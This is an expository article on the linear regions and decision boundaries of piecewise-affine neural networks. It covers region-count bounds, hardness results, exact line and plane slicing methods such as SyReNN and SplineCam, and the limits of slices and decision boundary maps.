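Results for a limited domain can still be useful. An aircraft controller only has to work within certain limits on speed, distance and angle, so a list of the regions within those limits may be all we need. But someone validating a network would have to check that the benchmark's domain is as large as the one in which the network will operate. The number of regions can rise steeply as the domain grows, so a fast result on a small domain is weak evidence that a larger one will also be fast.

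### How the regions fit together

The time per region depends partly on how many neighbours each region has. Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost all weights, regions in a network with d inputs have at most 2d neighbours on average, however many units and layers the network has.

The main idea is to start with an uncut input space and add one unit at a time. If the new unit's boundary has A pieces, each cutting one region in two, it adds A regions and A facets. The boundary also cuts B existing facets in two, which adds B more facets.

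The B places where the new boundary crosses old facets divide the boundary into its A pieces. The boundary has d − 1 dimensions, so by induction its pieces have at most 2(d − 1) neighbours each on average. Each crossing separates two pieces, so B is at most (d − 1)A. The new boundary therefore adds at most A + (d − 1)A = dA facets, or d for each new region. Each facet separates two regions, so the average number of neighbours is at most 2d.

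The triangle network has seven regions and nine facets, so its regions have 18/7, or about 2.6, neighbours on average, well below the limit of four. Larger networks come closer to the limit. Gaines and Bi measured an average of 9.8 for a network with five inputs and four hidden layers of 16 units, where the limit is ten.

This helps a program that crosses facets. In a network with eight inputs and 512 hidden units, a region has at most 16 neighbours on average, rather than 512. But the average counts all regions equally, and the vast majority contain no data. Gaines and Bi found that in networks trained on house prices and images, regions with training data tended to have more than 2d neighbours, so the regions that matter most in use may be more complicated than average.

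Gaines and Bi also bound the diameter of the region graph, which is the largest number of facets on the shortest route between any two regions. They show that it is at most (m + 1)^ℓ, where m is the number of units in the widest layer and ℓ is the number of hidden layers. The bound doesn't depend on the input dimension, even though the number of regions grows exponentially with it.

For four layers of 16 units, the bound on the diameter is 17⁴, or 83,521. Gaines and Bi estimated the actual diameter at about 76 with four inputs and 71 with five. These estimates are rough. For a single layer of 16 units and four inputs, they estimated 22.5, but the true diameter cannot exceed 16 because a straight path crosses each hyperplane at most once. A small diameter means that a program can get from one known input to another without crossing many regions, but it doesn't reduce the number of regions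 in a complete list.

### Why no program can be fast on every network

Better programs may extend these limits, but Stargalla and colleagues show that counting linear regions exactly is #P-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer. A fast method for it would therefore also give a fast way to count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The result holds for all six of their definitions of a linear region.

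With two hidden layers, it can be hard even to tell whether a network has more than one linear region. The proof uses satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Stargalla and colleagues build a network with one input per variable, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true, so the combinations are the corners of a cube. The network's output rises above zero only near corners that make the formula true. If there are none, the output is zero everywhere and the network has a single linear region.

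A formula with 30 variables and 100 clauses needs only 221 hidden units, but the cube has over a billion corners. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always decide whether a network has more than one linear region. This holds for the four definitions of a region that depend only on the function the network computes. If we define regions by on/off patterns instead, the question is trivial, but counting the regions is still #P-hard.

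Suppose the network in this construction answers 1 when its output is more than half the height of the peaks, and 0 otherwise. The answer 1 then has a decision region only if the formula can be true. So it can be hard to find out whether a network ever gives a particular answer, let alone map all the inputs that produce it.

Estimating the number of regions can also be hard. Stargalla and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks with n inputs and three or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard to approximate the count even within a factor of about 2ⁿ.

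These results all describe the worst case as networks grow. If the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed, the number of regions grows only polynomially with layer width, which is why exact extraction can succeed for a controller with three inputs.

### Which networks qualify

These methods can also work on networks with layers other than plain ReLU layers. According to Berzins, a network is piecewise affine if it combines affine operations, such as fully connected layers, convolutions and skip connections, with piecewise affine functions. These functions include ReLU, leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative totals by a small constant instead of setting them to zero), absolute value and max-pooling. Most of the programs described here handle only fully connected ReLU networks, but they could be extended to many of these layers.

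Networks with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, generally have no linear regions to list, because their output curves even where no unit seems to switch. Gaines and Bi say their results have no immediate implications for such networks. We could replace each smooth function with straight segments, but the extracted regions would then be exact only for the modified network, just as DIBA's regions are exact only for the threshold version of a sigmoid network.

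Exact extraction also doesn't carry over directly to today's language models, even small ones, because they use attention. Attention combines information from different parts of a text by multiplying values by weights, and both depend on the input. The product of two such quantities is generally not affine. For example, if the value is x and the weight is a sigmoid of x, the output follows a curve.

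An image classifier made of convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling qualifies, but if it has 150,000 inputs, nobody could list all its linear regions. Researchers can still compute the regions exactly on a two-dimensional plane through the input space.

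## Exact planar slices of large networks

Exact slicing works on large networks because only a tiny fraction of a network's linear regions meet any given plane. The time it takes depends far more on the network's layers than on the number of inputs.

### Reducing thousands of inputs to two

To choose a plane, we pick a point p and two directions u and v. Every input on the plane then has the form

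x = p + su + tv

where the numbers s and t give its position. A unit in the first hidden layer computes w·x + b, which on the plane equals

(w·p + b) + s(w·u) + t(w·v)

The three expressions in brackets are fixed numbers, so the unit's total depends only on s and t, and the unit switches along a straight line.

Suppose a unit with four inputs computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + 2x₄ − 1. If p = (1, 0, 0, 0), u = (0, 1, 0, 0) and v = (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8), the inputs on the plane are p + su + tv = (1, s, 0.6t, 0.8t). For these inputs the unit computes s + t, so it switches on the line s + t = 0. With 150,000 inputs the sums are longer, but the result has the same form. Because u and v here are perpendicular and have length 1, distances on the plot equal distances in the input space.

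Later layers stay the same because they receive only the outputs of earlier ones. On the plane, the network is therefore a ReLU network with two inputs. For example, 1,000 units in the first layer can cut a plane into at most 500,501 cells. In an 8,002-dimensional input space, the same units would make 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cells (about 10³⁰¹) if their hyperplanes were in general position, because every combination of on and off units could then occur.

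### Following a line

The calculation is simplest on a line. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced ExactLine, which divides the line between two inputs into pieces on which the network is affine. A first-layer unit's total changes at a constant rate along the line. If the total is q at one end and r at the other, and q and r have opposite signs, it reaches zero at a fraction q/(q − r) of the distance from the first end to the second.

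They illustrate this with a toy network for loans. Its inputs are a person's age and income in thousands of dollars, and it has two outputs:

- approval score = max(0, −1.7 × age + income + 3)
- extra premium = max(0, 2 × age − 1.3 × income + 3)

Suppose someone aged 20 earns $30,000 and expects their income to rise steadily to $50,000 at 30. The first total rises from −1 to 2 over those ten years, crossing zero a third of the way along, at age 23.3. The second falls from 4 to −2, crossing zero two thirds of the way along, at age 26.7. The approval score therefore stays at zero until 23.3 and then rises, while the premium falls steadily until it reaches zero at 26.7. The two crossings divide the line into three pieces, which together give the network's exact output at every point on it.

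In a deeper network, the first layer turns each piece into another straight segment, so the method can repeat the calculation for the next layer. Each layer of n units cuts a piece into at most n + 1 parts, so there are at most (n + 1)ᴸ pieces after L layers. For a fixed number of layers, this bound grows polynomially with the width. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that ExactLine often takes seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

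Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, counted the exact number of pieces on 200 random lines for each trained network. In every design they tested, the counts were a tiny fraction of the limit. One design had five hidden layers of 32 units, which gives a limit of 33⁵, or about 39 million.

Computing a network's behaviour exactly along a line can also reveal errors in methods that rely on sampling. Integrated gradients, a popular way to measure how much each pixel contributes to a classifier's answer, adds up the network's slopes along the line from a black image to the real one. Programs had always estimated this sum from sample points. Sotoudeh and Thakur calculated it exactly for three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and found that estimates with the recommended number of samples were off by 24% to 45% on average.

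### Cutting a polygon

*SyReNN*, by Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur, extends the method to planes. Their program, also called SyReNN, starts with a polygon on the plane. It adds a corner wherever a unit's total reaches zero on a side, as Berzins's edge method later did, and splits the polygon along the line between the two new corners. When no unit in the layer changes sign within any polygon, the program moves on to the next layer.

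In the triangle network with bounds of −3 and 3, the first unit's total is 1 − x₁ − x₂. This is negative at only one corner of the square, (3, 3), so the unit's line cuts off that corner, running from (3, −2) to (−2, 3).

SyReNN stores polygons as lists of corners rather than as inequalities, which are slow to work with in a space with thousands of dimensions. Sotoudeh and colleagues tried a standard tool that uses inequalities, and it took over 0.1 seconds to carry a single polygon through one layer of a small network. With corners, SyReNN analysed a whole slice with more than 30,000 pieces in about the same time. If the corners are listed in order, each neighbouring pair defines a side, so the program need not store the sides separately. Sotoudeh and colleagues know of no equally compact way to store shapes with more dimensions, and when they tried a version for such shapes, keeping track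 of all the faces took too much work.

SplineCam, which Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, describe, makes all of a layer's cuts to a polygon at once:

1. Find the points where the layer's lines cross one another and the polygon's sides.
2. Sort the points on each line and join neighbouring ones. The points and the segments between them form a graph.
3. Choose a side of the polygon, remove it from the graph, and search for the shortest path between its ends. The path and the side form a cycle, which encloses one region.
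4. Continue from the edges on that path. Each inner edge separates two regions, so the program uses it twice, once in each direction.
5. Within each region, carry the next layer's hyperplanes back to the plane and return to step 1 with the region as the new polygon.

Step 5 works because each unit of the next layer has a flat boundary within a region, as in full-dimensional extraction. On the plane, this boundary is a straight line. Treating the network's output as one more unit gives the decision boundary.

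For the triangle network with bounds of −3 and 3, the graph has 13 points and 19 edges. If the search starts with the side between (3, −2) and (3, 0), the shortest other path between these points goes through (1, 0). The resulting cycle encloses the part of the linear region beyond the corner (1, 0) that lies within the bounds.

Humayun and colleagues describe their search as heuristic, but its result is easy to check. By Euler's formula, a connected graph drawn without crossings encloses E − V + 1 regions, where E is the number of edges and V the number of vertices. Here that gives 19 − 13 + 1 = 7, the correct number of linear regions.

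Rounding errors can move SyReNN's corners slightly, but users who need certainty can check the result with higher-precision arithmetic.

### ACAS Xu and its unexpected turns

Exact slices are especially informative when the inputs have a clear meaning, as in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its networks have five inputs: the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each network has 300 hidden units and chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, or strong right.

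Sotoudeh and Thakur used ExactLine on a head-on approach in which only the distance varied. They found a stretch where the network answered "strong left" in the middle of a longer stretch of "weak left". Their plot of sampled distances for the same approach did not show it. A finer sample might have, but the analyst would not have known in advance how fine the sample needed to be. With a point every 100 feet, for instance, a stretch 90 feet long can fall between two points.

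SyReNN shows the whole plane of intruder positions, with the heading and both speeds fixed. Sotoudeh and colleagues point out an area behind the aircraft where an intruder on the left can trigger a weak left turn, towards the intruder. They also found small patches where the network output a strong turn although a weak one seemed right. These are good reasons to examine the network further, but to confirm that an advisory is wrong, we would need a reference for the same situation, such as the tables that the networks replace.

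They computed eight such slices, for four headings at a slow and a fast speed. Each had between 30,769 and 38,965 linear pieces and took about 0.1 seconds to compute. They compared SyReNN with DeepPoly, a program that calculates outer bounds on a network's outputs for a whole set of inputs. With the plane divided into 625 parts, DeepPoly took at least 25 seconds and could not determine the answer in most of the area of interest. With 10,000 parts, it took between 390 and 437 seconds, and the boundaries were still imprecise.

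Hyperlyve listed 39,835 regions for an ACAS Xu network with all five inputs free, hardly more than SyReNN found on a single plane. A plane meets each convex region in at most one piece, so a slice cannot have more linear regions than the space around it, and normally has far fewer. Unless the two studies used very different ACAS Xu networks, Hyperlyve's benchmark probably covered a much smaller domain than the one SyReNN sliced.

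### Speed on larger networks

The table below shows how the two programs performed on networks with many more inputs. SplineCam's timings date from 2023 and come from a machine with eight graphics processors, while SyReNN used one.

| Program | Network | Regions on the slice | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyReNN | Convolutional digit classifier, 3,604 units | 430,502 | 4.0 s |
| SyReNN | CIFAR-10 classifier, 1,810 units | 1,523,301 | 4.7 s |
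| SplineCam | One layer of 1,000 units, 8,002 inputs, random weights | 132,569 | 134 s |
| SplineCam | Five-layer classifier for two kinds of cat | 82,817 | 7.5 min |
| SplineCam | VGG16, 138 million parameters | about 1,000 | about 7 min |

The number of inputs has little effect on SplineCam's running time. When Humayun and colleagues increased the number of inputs to the one-layer network from 2 to 8,002, SplineCam became slightly faster, because fewer of the units' lines crossed the square they were analysing.

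Layer size matters much more. SplineCam found almost 1,000 regions per second in the one-layer network but only two or three per second in VGG16, a large image classifier, where it has to map the weights of many wide layers back to the plane for each region. At that rate, a slice of VGG16 with 100,000 regions would take over 11 hours. The time also grows with the area of the slice, and in a test on the smaller VGG11 it grew roughly in proportion.

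The VGG16 slice is exact only for a modified version of the network. Standard VGG16 uses max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small patch of an image. Humayun and colleagues replaced it with average pooling and with convolutions that skip positions. Their theory covers max-pooling, but *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) lists SplineCam's inability to handle it as a limitation. SyReNN can handle max-pooling.

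### Which method came first

SyReNN, which first appeared in 2021 and builds on ExactLine from 2019, computes exact decision boundaries on planes. Humayun and colleagues later called SplineCam "the first provably exact method" for computing a deep network's geometry, including its decision boundary, over a chosen part of the input space. That claim is incorrect, and their paper cites neither SyReNN nor ExactLine. For small networks, Melnik and Pollack drew exact regions for threshold networks in 1999, and Robinson and colleagues extracted them from ReLU networks in 2019.

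SplineCam's main advance was to apply exact slicing to a network as large as VGG16. It works directly with PyTorch models, and later researchers have used it to study training.

Claims to be first are easy to make here because separate groups keep developing similar methods. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) describes its plots of small two-input networks as probably the first to capture all the linear regions with exact boundaries.

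### Choosing the plane

An exact slice answers a question only about the plane that the analyst chose. There are three common choices:

| Plane | How to set it up | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two input axes | Fix all other inputs in p; point u and v along the two axes | How does the answer depend on these two quantities in this situation? |
| Three data points A, B and C | p = A, u = B − A, v = C − A | What happens between these known inputs? |
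| Random directions | Put p at a data point; draw u and v at random | What are the surroundings of this input typically like? |

Slicing along two input axes works well for a network like ACAS Xu, where an engineer can judge whether the advisory should change with distance. Each slice also depends on the values of the fixed inputs, which is why Sotoudeh and colleagues needed eight slices. For an image classifier, the two axes are the brightness of two pixels, and changing these alone rarely produces an interesting image.

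Every point inside the triangle between three images A, B and C is a blend of them. The point (s, t) is the image (1 − s − t)A + sB + tC, so s = t = 1/3 gives equal parts of all three. In one example, Sotoudeh and colleagues used three handwritten fives. The slice shows exactly where the network stops classifying the blends as fives and which digits it classifies them as instead.

Slices in random directions are useful for statistics. Humayun and colleagues computed a randomly oriented slice around each of 90 test images to compare networks trained with and without data augmentation (adding altered copies of training images). Augmentation clearly increased the density of linear regions in VGG11 but made less difference in VGG16.

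They also tested whether a slice's orientation matters, using 20 random slices around each of five images. The average region area varied 13 to 30 times less between slices than individual region areas varied within a slice. They suggest that one slice may be enough for such statistics. But averages vary less than the values behind them, so this comparison is weak evidence. The variation in the averages as a percentage would be more informative. And even if one slice gives a reliable average area, it may not show a typical decision boundary.

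Random directions can also be misleading about attacks. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared lines from an image towards an adversarial example with random lines from the same image. In ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, the adversarial lines typically crossed 1.78 times as many linear pieces per unit of length. A plane used to study an attack should therefore contain both the original image and the altered one.

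### Images on the decision boundary

A program that has computed the exact boundary on a slice can produce images that lie on that boundary. Humayun and colleagues did this for a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Images from the boundary between "top" and "trouser" had features of both, which they took as a sign that the boundary was well placed.

I don't find this very convincing, because every image on the plane is a combination of the three that define it. A blend of a top and a pair of trousers would look ambiguous whatever network we used.

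A slice of a digit classifier gave more useful evidence. The network misclassified one of the threes on the slice as a two, and some images from the boundary between twos and threes were clearly threes. The boundary therefore ran too far into the threes, at least on this plane, but a person had to look at the images to see this.

On the same plane of digit images, a fully connected network had 318 linear regions and a convolutional network had 8,814, despite having fewer parameters. On Fashion-MNIST, the counts were 1,364 and 28,222. A convolutional network applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so each set of weights can cut the plane many times.

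### How slices change during training

Slicing a network repeatedly during training can show when its boundaries settle. Humayun and colleagues followed their cat classifier through 300 passes over the training data. On the planes they plotted, the boundary changed little between passes 50 and 100, moved suddenly between 100 and 150, and stayed almost the same from 200 onwards.

Training for much longer can reduce the number of linear regions on a slice. In *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024) show a slice through three digit images, first when the network had almost no training error left and again after about 37 times as much training. The error had barely changed, but half of the linear regions had disappeared. Most of the rest had gathered along the decision boundary, leaving large regions around the training images. They expect this to make the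 network less sensitive to small changes in those images.

In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) suspected that this migration came from massive activations, a few values inside a network that grow far larger than the rest. They trained a digit classifier with four layers of 200 units and used SplineCam on a plane through three images. When they set the largest value entering the last layer to zero, the number of regions rose from 3,083 to 4,558, and boundaries reappeared close to the images.

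This tests the idea directly, but on one small network. For larger models, including language models, Fahradyan and colleagues replaced exact slices with an estimate called local complexity, which is the number of units that switch on or off between a few points placed around an input. In a small language model trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the four largest activations raised this number from 11.7 to 43.1, while zeroing four random ones left it almost unchanged.

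The same change reduced the share of predictions that stayed unchanged under attack from 59% to 2%. But it also reduced ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%, so it damaged the model in general. This makes it hard to tell how much of the lost robustness came from the boundaries moving closer.

The number of linear regions can fall during training whether or not the network learns a useful decision boundary. Qi and colleagues trained networks with two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units on random points with random labels, then counted every linear region in a square. Each network started with about 1,150 regions. With 500 training points, the count rose to 3,929 after 10,000 passes through the data. With 10,000 points, it fell to 68, and the network failed to form a useful decision boundary. In the digit classifier, by contrast, the number of regions halved while the training error stayed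 close to zero. A picture of the boundary can distinguish these cases when the count alone can't.

Some researchers use grids even where an exact picture is possible. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) approximates the regions of networks with two inputs by recording which units are on at evenly spaced points. The method is simple and works for any layer whose units switch on and off, but it misses regions that fall between the points.

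Balestriero and colleagues suggest slices with more than two dimensions for future research. *AffineLens* (2026) lists regions in the original input space within chosen bounds, but this brings back the computational demands of full-dimensional extraction.

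## What slices leave out

An exact slice fully describes the decision regions within its plane, but a network with ten inputs has eight more dimensions and an image classifier has thousands. A slice therefore proves only some of the conclusions it seems to support about the whole input space.

### What a slice can prove

Every point on a slice is an input that the network could receive, so an error we find there is real. If we find no errors, we have learned nothing about inputs off the plane, because a network that is wrong almost everywhere else could have the same slice.

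A non-convex patch in a slice also proves that the region it belongs to is not convex. Every slice of a convex region is convex, because the straight line between any two of the region's points on the plane lies in both the region and the plane. Two separate patches with the same answer do not prove non-convexity, because they may be the arms of one horseshoe-shaped region or belong to two convex regions.

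A path that stays inside a patch is also a path through the input space, so two points in the same patch belong to the same decision region.

A convex patch in a slice proves nothing about the rest of the region. In the earlier example of a ball of radius 1 with an empty core of radius 0.5, the slice at x₃ = 0.6 is a full disc that doesn't show the core. The slice at x₃ = 0 is a ring, which can mislead us about whether loops in the region can shrink to a point. A loop around the core cannot do so within the slice, but in three dimensions we can lift it over the core and shrink it there.

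The nearest boundary to an input on a slice is at least as far away as the nearest boundary in the whole space, so a slice can prove that the input is close to a boundary but not that it is far from one.

### The chance of hitting a region

Suppose a network gives a wrong answer inside a ball of radius r whose centre is a distance R from a reference input. How likely is a randomly oriented plane through the reference input to hit the ball?

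The plane meets the ball if the ball's centre is less than r away from the plane. The probability is the same if, instead of turning the plane, we keep it fixed and choose the direction to the centre at random. This direction is a vector of length 1. Let q be the length of its part perpendicular to the plane. The centre is then qR away from the plane, so we need the probability that q is less than r/R.

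The possible directions form a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. For a given q, three factors determine how much of the sphere's surface lies between q and q + dq:

- The perpendicular part can point anywhere on a sphere of radius q in the d − 2 dimensions outside the plane. The area of that sphere is proportional to q^(d−3).
- The part within the plane can point anywhere on a circle of radius √(1 − q²), whose circumference is proportional to √(1 − q²).
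- Increasing q by dq moves us a distance of dq/√(1 − q²) along the unit sphere.

When we multiply the three, the square roots cancel, so the probability density of q is proportional to q^(d−3). Integrating it from 0 to r/R, and dividing by the integral from 0 to 1, gives

P(hit) = (r/R)^(d−2)

| r/R | 4 inputs | 10 inputs | 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0039 | 2⁻⁷⁸², or about 4 × 10⁻²³⁶ |
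| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.43 | about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.0004 |

Suppose we look for a ball of radius r, centred at distance R from a reference point, by taking random planes through that point. If r/R is 0.5, we need 11 planes to have a 95% chance of hitting the ball at least once when the network has four inputs. With ten inputs we need 766, and with the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit we need about 10²³⁶. No speed-up of a program such as SplineCam could make that many slices feasible. Even when r/R is 0.99, so that the ball almost touches the reference point, only about one in 2,600 random planes through a digit hits the ball.

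The formula assumes unbounded planes. A bounded plot is even less likely to show the ball, because it may end before reaching it. Faulty regions of other shapes can be easier to find. If the network is wrong everywhere beyond some hyperplane, for example, almost every unbounded plane reaches the faulty region.

We can also make sure the plane hits the ball by passing it through the reference point and a point inside the ball, but only if we already know where the error is. The slice then helps us see the extent of an error that we found by other means, such as a search for adversarial examples.

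With the other inputs fixed, a network with d inputs has only d(d − 1)/2 planes along two input axes. That is ten for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, 45 for ten inputs, and 306,936 for a single image of 784 pixels. At four seconds per slice, roughly the time SyReNN took for a digit classifier, computing all the slices for that image would take about two weeks. They would show how the network classifies only those versions of the image with at most two changed pixels.

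### Random and adversarial directions

Random slices can make a nearby boundary look distant. If we treat the boundary near an input as flat and a distance D away, it appears on a slice through that input as a line at distance D/ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the boundary's unit normal after projection onto the slice. The squares of the normal's d coordinates add up to 1, and the slice spans two of the d dimensions, so ℓ² averages 2/d for a random slice.

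A randomly oriented plane through a data point cuts a locally flat decision boundary in a line, which is typically about √(d/2) times as far from the point as the boundary is, where d is the number of inputs. That factor is 20 for a digit with 784 pixels and 39 for a CIFAR-10 photograph with 3,072 inputs. To show the true distance, the plane has to contain the boundary's normal, which is the direction of the smallest adversarial change.

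In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured how the decision boundary curves near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in two small convolutional networks. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few. Many of the curved directions were the same from image to image, so the researchers collected 200 of them from 100 training images and confirmed that the boundary also curved along them near new images. In one of the networks, noise within these 200 directions caused many more errors than noise of the same size outside them.

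They then measured how much of a vector's length lies within the 200 directions. For random noise the share was 0.25 in both networks, about what we would expect by chance. For adversarial perturbations it was 0.64 in one network and 0.60 in the other, but for the difference between two images it was only 0.10 and 0.09.

The directions within a plane through three images are combinations of the differences between those images, so in these two networks such a plane would contain less of the fragile directions than a random plane does. It can show how the networks classify inputs between the images, but it is poorly suited to finding adversarial weaknesses.

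### Whether the images of a class share one region

When a slice shows several patches with the same label, it doesn't show whether they connect outside the plane. Fawzi and colleagues looked for connecting paths in CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. Their program first tries the straight line between two inputs with the same predicted label. If the line leaves that label's region, the program moves the midpoint by the smallest change that restores the label, then repeats the process on each half of the path.

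This produces a chain of straight segments. Looking only for such chains is enough, because Le and Phung (2019) prove in *When Can Neural Networks Learn Connected Decision Regions?* that if a path connects two points of an open region, a chain of straight segments also does.

Fawzi and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds:

- two photographs with the same predicted label
- a photograph and a picture of something else, altered until it received the same label
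- a photograph and random noise, altered in the same way

The program found a path for every pair, although it checked the label only at sampled points along each one. By the 3/n rule, we can be 95% confident that it would fail for fewer than 0.3% of pairs of each kind.

The regions were connected but not convex. About 80% of straight lines between two images stayed inside the region, while mixtures of five or more images usually fell outside it. One slice shows a straight line between two images of the same class that passes through four other regions. Drawing a path that stayed inside required stitching several slices together.

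*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports similar results for images that a network classified as ships. Of the straight lines between these images, 89% stayed in the "ship" region, and chains of such lines connected every pair. The paper concludes that the region is star-shaped, meaning that straight lines from some central point reach every other point without leaving the region. The chains don't establish this. Short straight steps also connect any two points in a ring, but no point in a ring can reach all the others by straight lines that stay inside it.

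These experiments suggest that separate patches on a slice of an image classifier often belong to one region, so counting patches would overstate the number of regions. They don't show that a class has only one region, because each search starts from inputs the researchers supply and would miss a small separate region unless one of those inputs lay in it.

### Loops and hidden holes

Paths cannot reveal holes. Swaminathan and Akgün point out that high dimension alone does not remove holes. If we remove a thin straight wire from three-dimensional space, a loop around the wire can no longer shrink to a point. The same happens in d dimensions if we remove a flat set with d − 2 dimensions. A typical plane crosses such a set at a single point, so even a slice through the hole shows only a dot.

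They filled all 6,000 loops they tried in six ImageNet classifiers. Their program starts with the simplest surface through the four images. Where it finds a wrong label, it divides the surface into smaller patches and moves the new corners back into the region. Depending on the network, between 6.5% and 41.5% of the loops needed no division.

Because the program succeeded in every test on the real classifiers, a control test checked whether it could fail. It used an artificial region with a known hole, shaped like a ring in two coordinates and unrestricted in the other 3,070. When the hole had a radius of at least half a grey level, the program correctly failed to fill a loop around it. When the radius was a quarter of a grey level or less, the program missed the hole and reported success. It could therefore have missed similarly small holes in the real classifiers.

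Swaminathan and Akgün also compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The program filled all 2,000 loops in the trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in the untrained ones. This suggests that training makes regions simpler, but one untrained network gave the same answer for all 10,000 test images, so they had to shift the untrained networks' scores to get varied answers. Also, a loop that the program failed to fill does not necessarily surround a hole.

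### Comparing networks on the same slices

A single plane may be unrepresentative, but we can average over many. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) drew 500 planes, each through three CIFAR-10 images, and recorded the networks' predicted classes at 2,500 points on each. Their reproducibility score is the share of points where two networks predict the same class.

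Two training runs of ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, disagreed at 16.3% of the points on the slices. These networks classified about 95.3% of test images correctly, so two of them can disagree on at most about 9.4% of those images. Networks that look almost interchangeable on test images can therefore differ noticeably at points between the images.

The slices also showed consistent differences between network designs. In a slice through images of an aeroplane, a frog and a bird, two kinds of network without the usual convolutional structure repeatedly had an "automobile" region, which the convolutional networks lacked. Fully connected networks had more fragmented regions than the others. Nobody can say which network classifies a blend of a frog and a bird correctly, so these differences can't be counted as errors.

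Somepalli and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 at different widths after giving 20% of the training images wrong labels. At the width just large enough to fit nearly all the training data, the test error peaked and the slices broke up into many small regions. Wider networks had smoother slices and fewer errors. Here the slices add to the test score by suggesting how the extra errors arise.

Decision regions looked different on planes far from real images. When Somepalli and colleagues shuffled the pixels of three images and drew a plane through the results, the regions were large and smooth, with little detail. They prove that if a network's output changes slowly enough across the input space, it must be nearly constant over most of that space. For example, suppose an output for CIFAR-10 images can rise from 0 to 1 only over a distance of at least a fifth of the diagonal of the cube of possible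 images. Then more than 99% of random images have an output within 0.1 of the median.

Ordinary classifiers don't satisfy such a strict condition, so the theorem doesn't fully explain the uniform planes. An adversarial change of eight grey levels in every pixel is only 3% as long as the diagonal, but it can change the answer completely. Still, three quite different kinds of network all produced clean slices through noise, so we should be wary of taking such a slice as a sign of quality.

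### Decision boundary maps

A plane through three images leaves out the rest of the data. Decision boundary maps are meant to show a whole dataset together with the classifier's regions. Utrecht University's *Constructing Classifier Decision Boundary Maps* gives the basic recipe:

1. Project the data onto a plane with a method such as t-SNE, which tries to keep similar inputs close together.
2. For each pixel of the picture, use an approximate inverse of the projection to compute a matching input.
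3. Run the classifier on that input.
4. Colour the pixel according to the answer.

*Image-based Visualization of Classifier Decision Boundaries* (Rodrigues, Hirata and Telea, 2018) describes an early method that computes several inputs for each pixel and makes the pixel greyer if the classifier's outputs for them disagree. The paper compares maps of three classifiers on a dataset with 19 features and seven classes. All three maps used the same projection, so any differences between them had to come from the classifiers. The most accurate classifier's boundaries were visibly different in several places, and these differences were very hard to spot in plots of the data points alone.

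Wang (2025), in *Enhanced Decision Maps for Exploring Classification Models*, shows that such a map covers only a slice of the input space, along a curved surface. He took data with three features and plotted, in three dimensions, the input that belonged to each pixel. With all three mapping methods he tried, these inputs formed a surface that passed near the data. The map shows a decision boundary only where the boundary crosses this surface. *Exploring Classifiers with Differentiable Decision Boundary Maps* likewise describes the maps as a slice of the classifier's outputs.

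With more inputs, Wang counted the directions in which neighbouring points vary noticeably. Images of handwritten digits varied in about 20 directions, but after he projected them and mapped them back, they varied in only 2.5 to 7.6, depending on the method. Across most of each map, the inputs represented by its pixels varied in only two directions.

The curvature makes maps harder to interpret than planar slices.

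| What we see | On an exact planar slice | On a decision boundary map |
|---|---|---|
| The answer at a point | Correct for that input | Correct for the reconstructed input, which may differ from the data point plotted there |
| A non-convex patch | The region is not convex | No conclusion, because straight lines on the map usually correspond to curves in the input space |
| Two points in one patch | They belong to one region | They belong to one region if the inverse projection is continuous and no gap lies between the pixels |
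| The distance to a boundary | At least the true distance | No fixed relation to the true distance |

### Measuring a map's errors

Because data points generally lie off the surface, a map can show a point in the wrong colour even if the classifier classifies it correctly. The classifier f may assign different classes to a data point x and to P⁻¹(P(x)), where P is the projection and P⁻¹ its approximate inverse. Wang measures this with data consistency, the share of data points for which the two classes agree.

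In one application, a classifier used trace elements in the mineral pyrite to identify the type of deposit it came from. It classified 91% of the test samples correctly. The map's data consistency was 90%, meaning that one test sample in ten landed on a colour that differed from the classifier's answer. Wang concludes that the map predicts the classifier's behaviour accurately, but these mismatches matter a great deal if we are looking for the 9% of samples that the classifier gets wrong.

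Data consistency checks only the pixels where data points land. To check the other pixels, Wang projects a pixel's reconstructed input back onto the map, reconstructs it again and checks whether the classifier's answer has changed. He repeats this up to ten times to measure the map's stability. A map that is right at every data point can still be unreliable between them. On an easy artificial dataset, all three methods had perfect data consistency, but one had an average stability of only 0.80, compared with 0.99 for the other two.

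Wang compared the three methods on four real datasets with up to four kinds of classifier, and no method was best in every case. Whatever the classifier, one method tended to produce radial patterns, another rounded blobs, and the third more irregular shapes with isolated islands. The shape of a region on a map therefore depends partly on the mapping method.

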